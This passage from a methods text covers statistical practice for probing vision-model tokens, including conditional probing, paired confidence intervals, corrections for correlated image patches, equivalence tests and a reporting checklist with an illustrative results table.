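Object and background tokens can contain different information even when the gap is zero. A probe might identify the animal from background tokens in photographs with distinctive scenery, and from object tokens in photographs where the face is visible. If the two groups of photographs are equally large, O equals B, even though each kind of token contains information that the other lacks.

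Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a score for this situation. Their usual example is a language model's vector compared with a baseline vector that depends only on the word. For images, let b be a background token and h an object token from the same image. The score is

Perf([b; h]) − Perf([b; 0])

where the square brackets join two vectors end to end, 0 is a vector of zeros of the same length as h, and Perf is the performance of a probe trained on that input. The object token gets credit only for what the background token lacks, and it loses nothing for lacking what the background token has.

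Suppose that in the ten-way case, both probes are right on 55% of the test images, only the object probe on 27%, only the background probe on 6%, and neither on 12%. A joint probe that was right whenever either probe was right would reach 88%. Adding object tokens to the background probe would then gain 27 points, and adding background tokens to the object probe would gain 6. A real joint probe could do worse if the two signals often conflict, or better if combining two weak signals is enough to identify the object.

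Hewitt and colleagues tie the score to a quantity called V-information, which measures how much a chosen family of probes can learn about a label. If H(Y|b) is the lowest log loss that any linear probe can reach from b, the conditional score estimates

H(Y|b) − H(Y|b, h)

This definition assumes the best probe in the family, so the researcher needs enough data to get close to it.

Conditioning changed one of their results considerably. In RoBERTa, a language model, the ordinary difference scores suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. The conditional scores showed that only the part already available from the word itself decays, while the part that depends on context persists into deeper layers. In ELMo, conditioning reduced the first layer's lead over the second from 0.04 bits to 0.02. It made no difference for named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa.

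In the image version, two tokens may beat one simply because their noise partly cancels, so replacing the zeros with a second background token b′ gives a stricter comparison. If [b; b′] does as well as [b; h], the extra accuracy came from having a second token, not from that token's location on the object.

### Intervals for paired accuracies

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for comparing two language models on the same questions, and they carry over directly to two probes on the same images. For each test image i, let dᵢ be the object probe's score minus the background probe's, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard error of the average difference is

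SE = √(Var(d)/n)

With 1,000 test images and one token of each kind per image, d is 1 on 27% of the images, −1 on 6%, and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.21 and its variance is 0.33 − 0.21² = 0.286, so the standard error is 0.0169. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or 21 ± 3.3 percentage points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from different images would give ± 3.8. Pairing narrows the interval because some images are easy or hard for both probes.

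The same calculation applies to the object-removed baseline, which was 34% in this example. If the background probe is right only on the intact version for 34% of the images and only on the edited version for 7%, the object contributes 27 ± 3.6 points. Subtracting the 10% chance accuracy from the 34% baseline leaves 24 ± 2.9 points available without the object, if chance is known exactly. To estimate the uncertainty in the chance-corrected gap, G, the researcher can resample whole images many times and recompute G for each sample. An approximate formula gives 0.29 ± 0.04.

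Few of the published comparisons include confidence intervals, but some can be estimated roughly from the set sizes. With Khajuria and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, accuracy was four points higher for object tokens than for random tokens, averaged over six sets of photographs. A tenth of each set was used for testing, so the smallest had only about 94 test images. If accuracy was similar in all six sets, the unpaired 95% interval is about ± 2.7 points, so the difference is probably real but could be anywhere from about one point to seven.

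These intervals account only for the choice of test images. Training the probe on different images or from a different random start would change the results slightly, so the researcher should repeat the training several times and report the spread. The researcher should also choose the best layer using validation images, because picking the largest of a dozen gaps on the test images exaggerates the gap.

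### Patches from one image are not independent

A researcher who tests 50 background patches in each of 1,000 images has 50,000 predictions but not 50,000 independent observations. If the scene is a typical farm, most of its patches will suggest "cow" and be right or wrong together. With m patches per image and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the effective number of observations is

n_eff = (number of patches) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

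With m = 50 and ρ = 0.4, the divisor is 20.6, so the 50,000 patches are equivalent to about 2,400 independent ones. Treating them all as independent gives a background accuracy of 61 ± 0.4 points, but the correct interval is about ± 1.9. Adding more patches per image hardly helps, because n_eff can't exceed the number of images divided by ρ, which is 2,500 here. Doubling the number of images would double n_eff.

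Language-model benchmarks have the same problem when several questions refer to one text. Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the ratio was only 1.10. The correction therefore has to be estimated from each benchmark's own data, and Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions.

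The easiest correction is to average the scores over the patches within each image, take one difference per image, and apply the paired formula to the 1,000 differences. This weights every image equally, whereas pooling all the patches gives more weight to images that contribute more patches. The two averages can differ if large objects are easier to recognise, so a study should state which it used.

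Averaging over patches also narrows the paired interval. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging repeated answers can reduce the paired standard error on a set of 164 programming questions from 4 points to between 1 and 2. But if the differences for patches in the same image have a correlation of 0.4, averaging over more patches can reduce the standard error by at most 37% from its value with one patch per image.

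### Showing that two accuracies are about equal

A non-significant difference between background and object tokens doesn't establish that background tokens do about as well, a claim the broadcast view often depends on. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that such a result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

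Suppose object accuracy is 82% and background accuracy is 80% on 100 test images. Only the object probe is right on 12% of the images, and only the background probe is right on 10%. The gap is 2 ± 9.2 points, which isn't significant. But the data are also compatible with a gap of 11 points, so they don't show that the background probe does about as well as the object probe.

An equivalence test starts from a margin Δ, the smallest gap that would matter for the claim. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends specifying Δ in advance, because anyone who has seen the result can choose a margin to fit it. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +Δ or more and one against a gap of −Δ or less. Both tests reject at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −Δ and +Δ.

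The 100-image study does not show equivalence within a margin of 5 points, because its 90% interval runs from −5.7 to 9.7. With 1,000 images and the same percentages, the interval would run from −0.4 to 4.4, which is narrow enough to show equivalence. With 4,000 images, the gap would be significantly different from zero but still small enough to count as equivalent.

The margin should depend on the task, because a five-point margin is 7% of the above-chance accuracy when O is 82% and C is 10%, but 50% of it when O is 60% and C is 50%. A claim that background accuracy is at chance also needs a margin, since failing to beat chance on a small test set is equally weak evidence.

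The whole procedure can be tested on a case where the true difference is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model, resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. The equivalent for patches is to split each image's background tokens randomly into two groups and compute the gap between them. If the interval for this gap excludes zero much more than 5% of the time over many repetitions, the intervals are too narrow.

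### What to report

A reader can judge a background baseline if the study reports:

- The encoder, layer, probe target and categories, and how the layer was chosen.
- The mask, buffer and distance rules, how many objects they excluded, and whether the background includes high-norm tokens.
- All four accuracies from the two-by-two design, and whether the tokens were centred before transfer.
- The number of training images and of tokens per image, the pooling, the type of probe and the search over its settings.
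- The unit of the split (image, patient or video).
- Object, distant and object-removed accuracy beside background accuracy, with chance and the accuracy from position and label frequencies alone.
- The raw and chance-corrected gaps, with paired intervals that treat each image as one unit, and the number of test images.
- The equivalence margin, and when the researchers fixed it.

The next table matches invented patterns of results to the claims they would support. All numbers are percent accuracies from separately trained probes in a ten-way task. "Object removed" uses the same patch positions as "background", and "floor" is the larger of chance and the accuracy from position and label frequencies alone. The claims are about what a linear probe can decode. Calling two numbers equal assumes that they passed an equivalence test.

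| Object | Background | Distant | Object removed | Floor | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Identity is readable almost only on the object |
| 82 | 61 | 25 | 14 | 10 | The object adds information mainly to nearby patches, if a buffer rules out mask errors |
| 82 | 80 | 80 | 13 | 10 | Information from the object reaches the whole image, and its own tokens have little advantage |
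| 82 | 61 | 55 | 34 | 10 | The scene and the object both contribute to background accuracy |
| 82 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 10 | Scene cues, or traces left by the removal, are enough to explain background accuracy |
| 82 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 59 | Position and label frequencies are enough to explain background accuracy |
| 45 | 70 | 72 | 15 | 10 | Some background tokens are a better source than the object's own, possibly high-norm ones |
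| 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | The probe reads little anywhere, so the result doesn't locate identity |
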